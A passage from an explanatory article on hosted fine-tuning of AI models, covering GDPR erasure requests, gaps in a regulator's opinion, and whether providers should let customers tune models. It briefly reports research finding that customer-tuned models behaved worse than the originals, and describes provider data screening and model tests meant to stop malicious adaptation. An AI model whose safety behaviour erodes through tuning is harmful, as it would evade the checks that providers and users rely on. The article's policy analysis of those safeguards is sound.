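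People can also ask a company to erase their data. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* says this can be technically difficult once a model has learned from the data. The company can avoid the difficulty by retraining the model without that data, but only if the service still offers training. Microsoft promised GPT-4o customers that they could keep using their models for six months after training ended, so a customer that receives a valid erasure request in those months might have to give up the model.

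A&O Shearman lists automated decisions, profiling and special category data among the subjects the Board left out of its opinion. Under the GDPR, special category data includes health information, which appears in many insurance claims and nearly every medical image. The opinion therefore gives hospitals and insurers only partial guidance, and both need legal advice before they upload anything.

### Should providers let customers tune models?

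The main objection to customer tuning is that a provider assesses the safety of one model and customers then use thousands of others. Most of the evidence comes from researchers such as Lee, Kim and colleagues and Gulati and Raval, whose tuned models behaved worse than the originals. The European Commission accepts the objection for very large modifications, because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the Commission's one-third limit will change a model's systemic risk.

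In its FAQ, the European Commission defends the high limit on the ground that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Microsoft also defends tuning, provided someone checks the result. When it introduced tuning for GPT-4, it wrote that it wanted to stop "bad actors" from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes, and presented its data screening and model tests as a response. A hosting company can also switch off a tuned model if it discovers a problem later, but nobody can do that to a copy of an open-weight model on a customer's own computers.

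Restricting hosted tuning may therefore send some customers, such as clinics that need to tune on photographs of patients, to the open-weight tuning that Sawers mentions, where no provider checks the result. The number who have moved is unknown. Others will not tune a model at all, because a newer one works well enough with a good prompt, which is the reason OpenAI gave for closing its service.

The case for hosted tuning depends on the quality of the provider's checks, which outsiders can't assess yet. A customer whose model passes OpenAI's 13-category test doesn't know whether it would also pass Microsoft's four-category test, or whether either test includes images. Providers could show whether they test with images by publishing a description of their test requests, which would reveal nothing about any customer's data.
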